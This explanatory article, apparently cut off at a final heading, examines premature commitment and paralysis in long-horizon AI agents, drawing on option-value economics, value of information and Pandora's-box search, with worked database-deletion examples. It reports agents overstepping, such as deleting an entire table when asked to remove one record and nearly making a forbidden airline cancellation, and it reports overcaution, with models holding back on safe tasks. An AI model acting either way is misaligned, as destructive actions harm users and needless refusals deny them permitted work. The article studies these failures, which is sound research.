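# Premature commitment in long-horizon agents and how to keep decisions open

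## What it means for an agent to commit too early

An agent commits prematurely when it settles on a plan, adopts a reading of the evidence or takes an action it cannot undo, even though waiting, looking further or asking would have been worthwhile. People make this mistake too, and operations researchers studied choice under uncertainty decades before language models existed. AI agents are especially vulnerable to it because they take many steps with little supervision, and each step depends on the earlier ones.

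The opposite failure is paralysis, in which an agent checks and asks questions for so long that the delay does more harm than any answer could prevent. Much of what makes an agent less hasty also makes it slower, so someone has to decide how much delay is acceptable.

### The agent loop

The software developer Simon Willison gathered 211 definitions of "agent" from people on Twitter before settling on his own, which is a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. A tool is any program the model can call, such as a web search, a file editor or a payment system.

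Anthropic's guide *Trustworthy agents* describes a loop in which the model plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes or needs a person. Suppose the model is filing receipts from a business trip. It transcribes each photo, extracts the amount and the vendor, and submits the claim. The expense system then flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The model has now learned that a cap exists, and that it doesn't know what the cap is or what other rules might apply. It may ask whether to fetch the company's expense policy before trying again, a question it could not have included in a plan made at the outset.

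A long-horizon agent works on tasks that take many turns of this loop, though there is no agreed minimum. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the median stretch of unbroken work by Claude Code, the company's programming agent, lasted about 45 seconds, while the longest 0.1% ran for more than 45 minutes.

A trajectory is the full sequence of actions and observations in one run. Early actions affect later ones in two ways, both explicit in the formal set-up of *ReflectPO* (2026), a paper on training agents. An early action changes the environment, and it stays in the history that the model reads before choosing its next action. An assumption made at step two is therefore part of the input at step three. Later actions can correct an early error or compound it.

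### What the agent cannot see

An agent rarely sees the whole state of the world it acts on. It may see only a web page, a log line or the first rows of a table. This is called partial observability, and the standard treatment is *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998). The paper's running example is a robot in an office building where many corridors look alike and the robot's wheels sometimes slip. The robot cannot observe its position directly, so it keeps a belief, which is a probability for each place it might be.

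A small example of theirs has four squares in a row. The third is the goal, and the other three look identical. The robot starts with a probability of one third on each of squares 1, 2 and 4. It tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise sends it west, and a wall at either end keeps it in place. It does not see the goal. The probabilities become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. It moves east again, still sees no goal, and they become 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The robot has learned a good deal from seeing nothing. The rule behind these numbers is

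b′(s′) ∝ O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s)

Here b(s) is the old probability of state s, T(s, a, s′) is the chance that action a leads from s to s′, and O(s′, a, o) is the chance of observing o on arriving at s′. The robot works out where the action could have taken it, then weights each place by the chance of seeing there what it saw.

A policy is the rule that turns a belief into an action. Kaelbling and colleagues argue that acting on the most likely state works in some cases but fails in general. A lost robot should stop and read a sign, but a robot that stores only its best guess of where it is cannot tell that it is lost. They also do not separate actions that change the world from actions that gather information, because nearly every action does both. For example, stopping to ask delays the robot, and driving ahead may reveal a dead end when the robot crashes into it.

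Language models do not usually work this way internally. In the setup of *Represented but Not Used* (2026), the model chooses its action from the history of its observations and need not keep a table of probabilities. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) notes that computing the ideal policy exactly is PSPACE-hard over a finite horizon, which makes it impractical beyond small cases, and undecidable over an infinite one. Some designs make the belief explicit. *Agent-BRACE* (2026) splits the agent into one model that writes down its beliefs with stated probabilities and another that acts on them. In most agents the belief stays implicit, and researchers have to infer it.

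### Three kinds of commitment

Take an agent that has copied a customer database to a new server and may now delete the original. The copy is complete with probability 0.9. The payoffs, in arbitrary units, are these:

| | Copy complete (0.9) | Copy incomplete (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the original | +10 | −40 |
| Do not delete | 0 | 0 |

The agent can delete the original at once, or wait a few days to see whether anyone reports a missing record. It can check the copy against the original or ask the person responsible for the data. It can also make the deletion reversible, for instance by moving the original to an archive that keeps it for a month.

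A commitment is a choice that later steps build on and that is hard or impossible to reverse. The clearest kind is an irreversible action, such as a deletion, whose effects the agent cannot reasonably undo. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives deleting a record, submitting a form and triggering a payment as typical cases, and adds that an early irreversible action can limit which corrections remain possible for the rest of the run. Anthropic had Claude classify a sample of 998,481 tool calls one at a time, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, if calls were independent, a run of 100 calls would include at least one irreversible call about 55% of the time. Irreversible calls probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so that figure gives only a sense of scale.

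Before the deletion, the agent made a plan-defining choice when it took an instruction to "move" the database to mean copying the data and then removing the source. The user could correct that reading with one sentence, so the choice is reversible in principle, but it shapes most of the steps that follow. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite a failure from Microsoft's AI Red Team in which an agent asked to "get rid of" one record deleted the entire table. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) traces much long-horizon failure to choices like these, because an agent that picks each step because it looks best locally commits itself early, and the damage grows with the length of the task.

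The third kind is a settled interpretation of the evidence. When the copying program printed "done", the agent assumed the copy was complete and interpreted everything it saw afterwards on that assumption. Mehta and Datta observe in *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) that nothing crashes when this happens. The run can look coherent even though the agent's first impression was wrong, and the agent may keep that impression after contrary evidence arrives, which is called lock-in. This kind of commitment is also the hardest of the three to find afterwards, because an assumption, unlike a deletion, usually leaves no log entry.

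Researchers also use "commitment" for things they can measure more directly. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use it for the point in a model's written reasoning after which its preferred action no longer changes. Mehta and Datta compare a model's internal states across repeated runs of the same question and treat high similarity as a sign of settling. Both measures can detect that an agent has settled, but not whether it settled too soon. In Mehta and Datta's data, the questions the agent mostly got right overlapped in similarity with those where it kept giving the same wrong answer.

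### When a commitment is premature

A commitment is premature if deferring had a higher expected value given what the agent knew at the time, regardless of how things turned out. Expected value is the average of the possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. Deferring means leaving the choice open while waiting, gathering evidence, asking someone or doing other work. It can be valuable in itself because it keeps later choices available.

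A wrong choice is not necessarily premature. Suppose the agent compares every record in the copy with the original, finds no difference and deletes the original, but the comparison program had a fault that nobody could have suspected. The company has lost data, but the deletion was not premature, because waiting longer did not look worthwhile. If the agent instead deletes the original without looking, when an easy comparison was available and worth making, the deletion is premature even if the copy happens to be complete.

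Scores based on outcomes don't show when an agent committed too early and got lucky. AgentBench, a widely used set of agent tests, grades its database tasks on the final state of the table. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian point out that an agent that guesses a record's identifier correctly therefore gets the same mark as one that verified it. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes an airline agent that passed only because the conversation ended before the agent could carry out a forbidden cancellation.

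"What the agent knew" should mean the evidence in its history, whether or not the agent used it. An agent that has "212 records skipped" in its copying log and deletes anyway should count as having known about the skipped records. Similarly, if the evidence supports 0.9 confidence and the model behaves as if it were 0.999, the decision should be judged using 0.9. Mehta and Datta similarly call settling premature when it comes before the agent has gathered or used evidence that would change its path. Their wording leaves out the effort needed to get the evidence, and the hard cases mostly depend on that effort.

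Not every bad move comes from committing too early. Okcu and colleagues had a model walk through a small maze drawn in text. In three of the failures they examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction and then walked into the wall, so more evidence would not have helped. The researchers split the expected loss from an action into two parts: what the agent gives up by not taking the best action under its own belief, and what it would gain from knowing the true state first. Looking around can recover only the second part. After the model had reasoned, that part made up slightly more than half of the loss, averaged over 3,194 decisions. This share is shaky because the whole maze was in plain view and the researchers decoded the beliefs from the model's internal activity, so some of the uncertainty may come from the decoder.

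### When deferral becomes paralysis

Evidence is seldom conclusive, so an agent that waited for certainty could wait forever. The robot on the four squares never rules out any of the three ordinary squares, however long it goes without seeing the goal, and a comparison of two databases can miss differences. The agent can instead ask whether more evidence could change its choice, and improve the result enough to justify the delay. If it would delete the original whatever a check showed, the check is of no use to that decision, even if it makes the agent more certain.

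Paralysis is deferring a decision when further waiting, checking or asking would lose more than it could gain. Whether a delay counts as paralysis again depends on what the agent knew at the time. A check that finds nothing wrong may well have been worth making, and an agent that stalls for a week without reason is still paralysed even if a fault happens to surface on the sixth day. Suppose the database agent has counted the records on both sides and the counts match. It counts again and learns nothing, because neither database has changed. Then it asks the owner to confirm a deletion she approved an hour ago. Nobody complains when the agent only misses a gain of 10 that it would probably have had, so this loss is harder to notice than a wrong deletion.

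The symptoms vary. A scoring guide in *ADORA* (2026), a paper on training reasoning models, describes "analysis paralysis" as heavy planning instead of interacting with the environment. The guide also covers models that end a task early out of overconfidence, and a single run could show both. *LHAW* (2026), which studies tasks with missing details, marks down agents that repeat a question, ask for something the task already states, or ask three or more questions with little improvement. An agent can also abstain too much, withholding a requested action and saying so when it should have gone ahead. *AgentAbstain* (2026) classes this as a calibration failure and gives the example of an agent that refuses whenever an instruction differs from what it expected.

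Developers worry both that agents will ask too many questions and that they will act too soon. In its guidance for Claude, Anthropic objects to asking more clarifying questions than a simple task needs, and also to taking actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even on request. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. That difference seems right, though Anthropic concedes that some questions may be unnecessary and some stops may come at the wrong moments.

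Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian measured both how often models act too early and how often they hold back needlessly. They ran seven models through 120 simulated office and server tasks in which some input, confirmation or approval was missing, and 24 in which nothing was missing. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, held back on 51% of the hazardous tasks and completed 22 of the 24 safe ones. Claude Opus 4.6 held back on 62% but completed only 7 of the safe ones, so much of its caution was misplaced. Written instructions to be careful did not reliably correct this problem. With a safety policy in its prompt, GPT-4o held back on 83% of the hazardous tasks, up from 53%, but completed only one of the safe ones, down from 19.

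## When waiting is worth more than acting now

An agent that holds back on every risky task avoids harm but gets little done, so it needs a way to tell which delays are worthwhile. Economists worked out the basic answer in the 1970s while studying wilderness preservation. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, showed that the usual comparison of costs and benefits is biased towards going ahead when a project is irreversible and more information is expected.

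The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, illustrates the problem with the example of a forest that its owner could clear for crops. The income from crops is fairly predictable, but nobody knows what the forest is worth, since it might contain valuable genetic material. In the chapter's example, keeping the forest permanently brings 320 if it turns out to be valuable and 60 if it does not. Keeping it for one period and then clearing it brings 140 either way. An owner who waits to find out can therefore collect 320 if the forest is valuable and 140 if it isn't, while an owner who decides today must choose one course for both cases. Conventional analysis replaces the forest's unknown value with its average and leaves out the possibility of waiting.

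### Waiting with and without news

Quasi-option value is the value of waiting with learning minus the value of waiting without it. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, derives it for two periods. In the first period someone either leaves a piece of land alone (0) or develops it (1), and development is permanent. The benefits in the second period, B₂, depend on something unknown, θ. A person who leaves the land alone and learns θ before choosing again can expect

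V(with learning) = B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}]

where B₁(0) is the first period's benefit from undeveloped land and E stands for the average over the possible values of θ. If the person learns nothing in the meantime, the value is

V(without learning) = B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

The two formulas differ only in the order of averaging and choosing. With learning, the person sees θ and then picks the better course, whereas without it they have to pick whichever course is better on average. Learning can't make the result worse, because the person could always ignore the news, so quasi-option value is never negative. This value doesn't come from disliking risk, since even someone indifferent to risk would find it worth waiting for news.

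Take the database agent again, which has a 0.9 chance of gaining 10 by deleting the original and a 0.1 chance of losing 40. Suppose the agent can wait a few days at a cost of 1, the price of keeping the old server running, and will then know for certain whether the copy is complete. (Real checks can miss errors, which makes them worth less.) Its prospects are

- delete now: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5
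- wait and learn nothing: 5 − 1 = 4
- wait and learn the truth: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 − 1 = 8

The quasi-option value is 8 − 4 = 4. The net gain from waiting is smaller, 8 − 5 = 3, because the delay itself reduces the agent's payoff. Once the delay reduces the payoff by more than 4, acting now is better than waiting. If the delay reduces it by 6, for instance, the news is still worth 4, but an agent that waits for it ends up 2 worse off than one that deletes straight away.

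An agent that overlooks the chance to learn compares 4 for waiting with 5 for deleting, and deletes at once. Arrow and Fisher corrected this error with a notional tax on the irreversible action, equal to the quasi-option value. A tax of 4 reduces the value of deleting now to 1, while waiting without news is still worth 4, which gives the correct difference of 3. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, accept a critic's point that nobody can estimate the quasi-option value separately and feed it into the decision. It comes out of analysing the decision properly. If a developer gave an agent a fixed penalty for irreversible actions, it would therefore be too high for some deletions and too low for others.

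### The investor's version

Business economists have studied the same problem in investment. A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to make an investment such as building a factory. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's book *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994) treats a firm that postpones an investment as keeping such an option. In one of their examples, a factory costs 1,600 to build and will make one widget a year forever. A widget sells for 200 today. Next year the price will move to 300 or 100, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, building now has a net present value of 600, so it looks worthwhile. Waiting a year and building only if the price has risen has a net present value of 773. The firm therefore gains 173 by waiting, even though it gives up a year's sales.

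This 173 is Dixit and Pindyck's option value, and it corresponds to the net gain of 3 in the database example. The quasi-option value is 227, because a firm that waited a year and learned nothing would have an investment worth only 545. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) explains that the two values are equal only in special cases. It credits Mensink and Requate with correcting Fisher, who had argued that the concepts were equivalent, and notes that Fisher later conceded the point. In both examples here, the two values differ by the amount lost by waiting without learning anything, which is 1 for the database and about 55 for the factory.

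When delay does enough harm that acting now is right, Dixit and Pindyck's value falls to zero, but the quasi-option value can stay well above zero. An agent that looked only at the quasi-option value would therefore wait too often.

### Why only the bad news counts

The threshold of 4 doesn't depend on how much the agent gains from a successful deletion. Let p be the probability that the action is a mistake, G the gain if it is right, L the loss if it is wrong and c the cost of the delay. Acting now is worth (1 − p)G − pL. Waiting for the truth is worth (1 − p)G − c, since the agent then acts only if the action is right. The gain appears in both and cancels, so the agent should wait if

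c < pL

which in the database example means a cost below 0.1 × 40 = 4.

Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, reached the same rule for investors. They should commit only when the cost of delay exceeds the probability that the commitment will be a mistake, multiplied by the size of the mistake. The 1983 version of the paper contains what economists now call the bad news principle. Only the severity of the possible bad news affects the willingness to commit today. Maoz (2004), in *More on Bernanke’s “Bad News Principle”*, explains why the size of the possible good news doesn't matter. If things go well, the firm that invested early and the firm that waited both collect the profits from then on, so those profits give no reason to prefer either choice.

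We can check this with the factory example. If the high price were 500 instead of 300, building now and waiting would each be worth 1,000 more, so waiting would still be ahead by 173. If the low price were 50 instead of 100, building now would be worth 250 less and the value of waiting would stay the same, so waiting would be ahead by 423.

An action's expected value is therefore a poor guide to whether the agent should take it now. Bernanke notes that an investment with a small positive value may deserve immediate commitment while a very valuable one should wait. If deleting the original would save 1,000 instead of 10, deleting now would be worth 896, but the agent should still wait because waiting would be worth 899. If deletion would save only 1 and an incomplete copy would cost only 5, deleting now would be worth just 0.4, but waiting would be worth −0.1, so the agent should delete immediately.

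The gain does come back into the calculation if the delay eats into it. If waiting forfeited half of the original gain of 10, the expected cost would be 4.5, more than the news is worth, and a bigger gain would be a reason to hurry. The gain also matters when acting blind is a bad idea to begin with. The alternative to waiting is then to leave the original alone for good, and the news is valuable because it may reveal that deletion is safe after all. In general the quasi-option value is the smaller of pL and (1 − p)G. With the database payoffs and a delay that costs 1, the options compare as follows:

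| Chance that the copy is incomplete | Delete now | Wait, learn nothing | Wait, learn the truth | Quasi-option value | Best course |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5 | 8.5 | 8.9 | 0.4 | Delete now |
| 10% | 5 | 4 | 8 | 4 | Wait |
| 20% | 0 | −1 | 7 | 8 | Wait |
| 50% | −15 | −1 | 4 | 5 | Wait |
| 95% | −37.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | Keep the original |

Waiting is best from 2.5% to 90%. New information is most valuable at 20%, where deleting and keeping look equally good to the agent.

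Overconfidence does harm at the low end of the range. An agent that puts the chance of an incomplete copy at 0.1% instead of 10% will value finding out at 0.04 instead of 4. It will then refuse to give up 1 to find out and will commit prematurely, even though it follows the right rule.

### When opportunities expire while information improves

The database agent can delete the original next week just as well as today, but in other decisions, waiting often means losing some of the choices. *When to Commit and When to Defer* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies these decisions with a model called a Maturing Markov Decision Process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a series of choices in which each action earns a reward and affects the next state. The maturing version divides the series into stages. At each new stage, the agent keeps what it knew, learns something more, and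 permanently loses at least one action.

An action is expiring if it will be gone at the next stage and persistent if it will still be there. Moving on to the next stage also counts as an expiring action. Liu and colleagues then compare three ways of handling the persistent actions:

- J(now) is the value of taking the best one immediately.
- J(delay) is the value of choosing one now and carrying it out in the next stage.
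- J(adapt) is the value of moving on, seeing the news and then choosing.

The information gain, also called the quasi-option value, is δ = J(adapt) − J(delay). The delay cost, c, is an upper bound on what the agent could lose by postponing any one persistent action without changing it, so J(now) − J(delay) is at most c. Waiting is therefore better than acting now by at least δ − c. In the database example, the persistent choices are to delete the original or to keep it for good. There, J(now) = 5, J(delay) = 4 and J(adapt) = 8, so the information gain is 4, the delay cost is 1, and waiting is better by 3.

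Suppose the hosting company also offers a discount on the new server that ends at midnight. Liu and colleagues prove in their first theorem, the Expiring-Actions-First Principle, that if c is no greater than δ, the agent can find a best decision for the current stage among the expiring actions alone. Tonight it only has to decide whether to take the discount or let it lapse, and the deletion can wait. The theorem holds because moving on to the next stage is worth at least J(adapt), which under this condition is at least as much as J(now), so no persistent action is worth more than moving on.

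The second theorem covers the case where c is greater than δ. The agent should then consider the expiring actions together with any persistent action that is worth more now than the best expiring one. This is close to a definition of "best", but Liu and colleagues use it to build a practical screening method. The agent calculates the value of a plan that starts with an expiring action and that it knows it can carry out. It can then discard any persistent action that would do no better than this plan even on optimistic assumptions. The proof also shows that an agent that waits when it should have acted loses at most c − δ for that decision. If c were 6 for the database delay, an agent that waited anyway would lose 2.

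Setting c correctly is the hard part. Liu and colleagues point out that waiting can cause a loss even when there is no fee for it. The bound has to cover everything that waiting changes, including resources that run down and later opportunities that disappear.

### Ordering stock on Monday or Thursday

Their main experiment simulates a shop that orders stock for 13 weeks. On Monday it can buy from a regular supplier at 1.0 per unit or a flexible supplier at 1.5. On Thursday it can buy only from the flexible supplier, but its forecast of which of three demand levels will occur is right 80% of the time, up from 58% on Monday. All orders arrive the following Monday, so the shop loses nothing by waiting until Thursday to place a flexible order.

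Liu and colleagues gave two kinds of policy the same information and the same amount of training. One could place flexible orders on either day, and the other had to wait until Thursday to place them. Over ten pairs of training runs, the policy that had to wait earned an average of 132.5 more on unseen test cases (95% confidence interval 56.6 to 213.0) than the unrestricted policy, which scored about 2,400. With seven ordering days a week and longer training, the gain was 214.6 (95.8 to 350.6).

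The free policy in the two-day version could have matched the restricted one by leaving its flexible orders until Thursday, but it hadn't learned to. The result shows that a learner with limited training does better when the designer has already worked out which decisions can wait, but it doesn't measure the value of waiting.

Both kinds of policy earned more when a better forecast arrived on Thursday, the free one by 286.1 and the restricted one by 354.5. Liu and colleagues suggest that deferring makes good information more valuable, but the evidence is weak. They chose 80% accuracy after trying several levels on the same test cases, and at 75% and 85% the difference between the two gains could be zero.

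The next experiment made waiting expensive. Liu and colleagues added a surcharge to flexible orders placed on Thursday and cut the amount available from the regular supplier. For the final ordering week, they computed the best plan exactly from 12 starting situations. When the surcharge is below about 0.54 per unit, a little over a third of the flexible supplier's price, the shop never needs to place a flexible order early. Above that, it needs to in some situations, and at a surcharge of 1, it needs to in half of them. Trained policies followed roughly the same pattern. A policy that always waited for Thursday did slightly better than one using the screening method at surcharges of 0 and 0.5, but it did worse at higher surcharges, trailing by 22.3 at a surcharge of 3.

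But over the full 13 weeks, always waiting beat free choice by 209.9 at a surcharge of 1, even though the exact calculation shows that the rule already excludes some of the best orders at that surcharge. It was clearly worse only at the highest surcharge, by 91.2. A crude rule in favour of waiting can apparently help an imperfect learner even when the rule is slightly wrong, as long as delay doesn't get too expensive.

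Results were similar for simulated transfers between five bank accounts. Restricting early choices to transfers that were about to become unavailable raised the learned policy's return by 117.7 and even improved a random policy. A planner that solved an optimisation problem at each step made the same transfers with and without the restriction. With ten accounts, the restriction helped the planner too, but much less than it helped the learned policy.

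The free policies made the opposite mistake in a maze where rockfalls close off rooms as clues to the treasure arrive. In the larger maze, they ended the first stage early 70% of the time, compared with 9% for the restricted policies, and so gave up rooms they could still have searched. They also collected fewer chests while the rewards were high.

All the learned policies in these experiments are small reinforcement-learning policies, not language models. The network in the main ordering experiment has 39,943 parameters, and the designers specified for each restricted policy which actions could wait. A language-model agent would usually have to work that out itself, perhaps from small print about when an offer ends, and these experiments don't test whether it can.

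### When waiting is worth nothing

Sometimes the agent has nothing to gain from a delay, however cheap it is:

- Nothing the agent could learn would change its choice. The OECD chapter gives the case of ignorance that no amount of research will resolve.
- The agent can reverse the action freely. *The Odd Notion of “Reversible Investment”* concludes that uncertainty has no effect on the timing of an investment that a firm can reverse, and for the same reason a reliable way to undo an action can take the place of waiting.
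- The chance to act will disappear before the news arrives. In Bernanke's model, an investor in the last possible period should go ahead if the project is worth more than it costs.
- The information comes only from acting. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of offshore oil, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough to sell. This strengthens the case for doing something now, though perhaps not for doing all of it. An agent that doesn't know whether a program will accept its files can submit one and see.

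Quasi-option value is never negative, so taking account of learning can only strengthen the case for waiting, but that case may still be too weak to justify delay. The economist A. Myrick Freeman criticised Arrow and Fisher's work partly for appearing to favour delay in every case, and Fisher and Hanemann replied that he had confused quasi-option value with the net benefit of waiting. Arrow and Fisher had themselves written that an irreversible action may still be worth taking. Irreversibility reduces the action's benefits, and the decision-maker then weighs the remaining benefits against the costs as usual.

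Waiting can also do permanent harm. The OECD chapter gives the example of climate policy, where postponing action avoids unrecoverable spending but allows irreversible warming. In the database case, suppose the old server has a security flaw, and keeping it running for a few more days brings a 5% chance of a break-in that would cause a loss of 100. That raises the expected loss from waiting by 5, to 6. The news is worth only 4, so the agent should delete the original now and accept a one in ten chance of losing records.

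It is uncertain how much any of this matters in practice, because there are few measurements. The OECD chapter describes a study of forests in Costa Rica by Bulte and colleagues, who found that quasi-option value justified keeping more forest but mattered much less than getting the forest's ordinary values right. An agent is probably in a similar position. The arithmetic is easy, and most of the difficulty is in estimating the chance of a mistake, the size of the loss and what the agent would lose by waiting.

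## When to stop gathering evidence and decide

In the cases so far, the agent has only had to wait for evidence to arrive. More often, an agent has to gather evidence by running a test, opening a file or asking someone, each of which takes time or money. So it has to choose what to look at and decide when it has seen enough.

### Pricing a check

The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from an observation made before it, less the cost of observing. Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, trace the idea to a 1966 paper by the decision analyst Ronald Howard. Let U(a, θ) be the payoff of action a when the unknown state is θ, let o be what the agent observes, and let c be the cost of observing. Then

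VOI = E[maxₐ E[U(a, θ) | o]] − maxₐ E[U(a, θ)] − c

In the first term, the agent chooses after seeing the new information, and in the second it chooses before, as in the formulas for quasi-option value.

In the database example, a perfect check is worth 4 before its cost, the same as the quasi-option value of waiting for the truth. An imperfect check can't be worth more than a perfect one, so the agent can skip any check that costs more than 4 without estimating its reliability.

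Suppose a real check catches an incomplete copy three times in four and never raises a false alarm. There are two possible results:

- It finds a fault, with probability 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075. The agent keeps the original and gets 0.
- It finds nothing, with probability 0.925. The copy is still incomplete with probability 0.025 / 0.925, or about 2.7%, and the agent deletes the original. This case contributes 0.9 × 10 − 0.025 × 40 = 8 to the average.

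With the check, the agent's expected payoff is 8, compared with 5 for deleting at once, a gain of 3. If running the check reduces the payoff by 1, the value of information is 2.

After a clean result, a second, different check with the same detection rate and independent misses would add about 0.81 (2.7% × 0.75 × 40). If that also came back clean, a third such check would add only about 0.21. If running a check subtracts 1, the agent should run one and delete if it comes back clean. If it subtracts 0.5, the agent should run a second check after a clean first result, and delete if that is clean too.

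An informative check can also be useless if no result would change the decision. Suppose a check catches 75% of incomplete copies but also raises an alarm for 40% of complete ones. An alarm raises the chance that the copy is incomplete from 10% to about 17%, and no alarm lowers it to about 4%. Deleting the original is better than keeping it as long as that chance is below 20%, so the agent would delete it in either case.

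An agent that picks whichever observation most reduces its uncertainty can waste effort on facts that wouldn't change its decision. *Value of Information* (2026) applies Howard's idea to communication between agents and users, and values information by how much it is expected to improve the final action. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) builds a benchmark on the same principle. Each task is an optimisation problem with some facts missing, and a solver computes how much each missing fact could change the best decision. The benchmark also includes control facts that leave the best plan unchanged, so it can separate useful questions from merely relevant ones.

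Gathering more evidence can lower an agent's reward even when it makes the agent's answers more accurate. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) gave a small language model 1,000 factual questions in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, a paper mainly about prompting and training agents to weigh the benefit of more evidence against the penalty for gathering it. Looking up a source multiplied the reward for a right answer by a random factor between 0.1 and 0.65. Always looking up a source produced right answers 57.8% of the time, against 22.6% for never doing so, but the average reward was slightly lower, at 0.213 against 0.226.

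### Pandora's boxes

An agent with several things to investigate needs an order to investigate them in, as well as a rule for when to stop gathering evidence and decide (a stopping rule). *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) presents the classic model, in which Pandora faces several closed boxes. Each box has its own opening fee, possibly a delay, and an unknown reward drawn independently of the others. She can open as many as she likes but keeps only the best reward she finds.

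Weitzman gives each box a reservation price. This is the sure reward that would leave Pandora indifferent between taking it and opening the box. If there is no delay, the reservation price z of a box with fee c and reward x satisfies

c = E[max(x − z, 0)]

Pandora should always open the closed box with the highest reservation price, and stop once her best find exceeds the reservation price of every box still closed.

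Under this rule, the option worth less on its own can come first. In Weitzman's example, a company can develop two technologies but will use at most one. Alpha costs 15, takes one year and will save either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two years and will save 240 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. At an interest rate of 10%, developing alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone only 19.7. The company should still start with omega, because its reservation price is about 58 and alpha's is about 56. Starting with omega is worth 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha, because the company won't need to pay for alpha if omega succeeds. An agent looking for the cause of a fault may likewise do well to test an unlikely explanation first, if confirming it would end the search.

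The reservation price comes from comparing stopping now with opening exactly one more box and then stopping. Looking one box ahead is enough here because the boxes are independent, so opening one gives no information about the rest. If the most promising box isn't worth its fee, none of the others will be. Weitzman warned that if rewards were correlated, the best strategy could become very complicated.

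Pandora also has to open a box before she can take its contents, while the database agent can delete the original without checking anything. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, drops this requirement and shows that both the order and the stopping rule can change. Suppose a student has offers from two schools, and each visit costs 0.25. School A is worth 1, 2 or 5 to the student, with probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. School B is worth 0 or 3 with equal probability. Under Weitzman's rule the student visits A first. If students can enrol without visiting, the student does better by visiting B first and, if B turns out to be worth 0, enrolling at A unseen. That plan is worth 2.63 on average, compared with 2.56 for visiting A first.

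With a third school, Doval finds that the best order for the later visits can depend on what the first visit shows, so no fixed ranking is optimal. According to *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (2022), the better of two simple policies still always earns at least half of the best possible payoff. One policy is Weitzman's rule, and the other is to take the box with the highest expected value without opening any.

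### The discounted version

Ding and colleagues use a variant closer to an agent's situation. Exactly one of K boxes holds a prize worth 1, and the agent knows the probability that each box holds it. At every step, the agent can either verify a box, which shows whether the prize is there, or commit to a box and end the game. Each verification multiplies the final reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Ding and colleagues compare this choice to fixing a bug, where the agent can write a test to confirm the cause or go straight to a repair.

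Suppose there are two boxes, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 of holding the prize, and the discount γ is 0.8. Committing to the likelier box is worth 0.7. Verifying that box first is worth 0.8, because if the prize isn't there, the agent knows it is in the other box and can commit to that one. The agent should therefore verify. If γ were 0.6, verifying would be worth only 0.6, and the agent should commit and accept a 30% chance of getting nothing. In general, with two boxes, the agent should commit whenever the higher probability exceeds γ.

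Ding and colleagues say that, for any number of boxes, the optimal policy is to commit if the top probability is above γ and otherwise verify the most likely remaining box. The agent should commit above γ, because it can collect at most γ after a verification. But the second half of the rule may not hold with three or more boxes, where a failed verification can leave the agent unsure, so verifying may be worth much less than γ.

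Take probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 and a discount of 0.6. We can work backwards from the end:

- If the first box turns out to be empty, the other two each hold the prize with probability 0.5. From there, committing is worth 0.5 and verifying is worth 0.6, so the agent would verify.
- Verifying the first box is therefore worth 0.6 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.48.
- Committing to the first box at once is worth 0.50.

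The agent should commit, even though 0.5 is below the discount of 0.6 and the stated rule calls for verifying. Meeting the threshold is sufficient for committing but not necessary.

The proof in the paper's appendix doesn't cover the threshold. Ding and colleagues argue there that the agent need only consider the likeliest remaining box, and then derive the backward calculation used above:

V(S) = max{q, γ(q + (1 − q) V(S without the likeliest box))}

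where S is the set of remaining boxes and q is the probability of the likeliest one. This recursion is correct. An agent that plans to verify up to m boxes and then commit to another can expect γp₁ + γ²p₂ + … + γᵐpₘ + γᵐpₘ₊₁, and this sum is largest when the probabilities run from high to low. The error also doesn't affect the experiments, because Ding and colleagues scored the models against the recursion.

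Their results suggest that the arithmetic is not the main obstacle. They tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 100 three-box problems. Given the probabilities and allowed to reason before answering, it followed the optimal policy 94% of the time. This fell to 23% without the probabilities, and to 20% with the probabilities but no reasoning. In one run without reasoning, the boxes had probabilities of 0.04, 0.68 and 0.28, and the discount was 0.2. The model verified the least likely box first, then the most likely, before committing to the third. That plan had an expected value of about 0.05, compared with 0.68 for committing to the most likely box at once.

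### Looking only one step ahead

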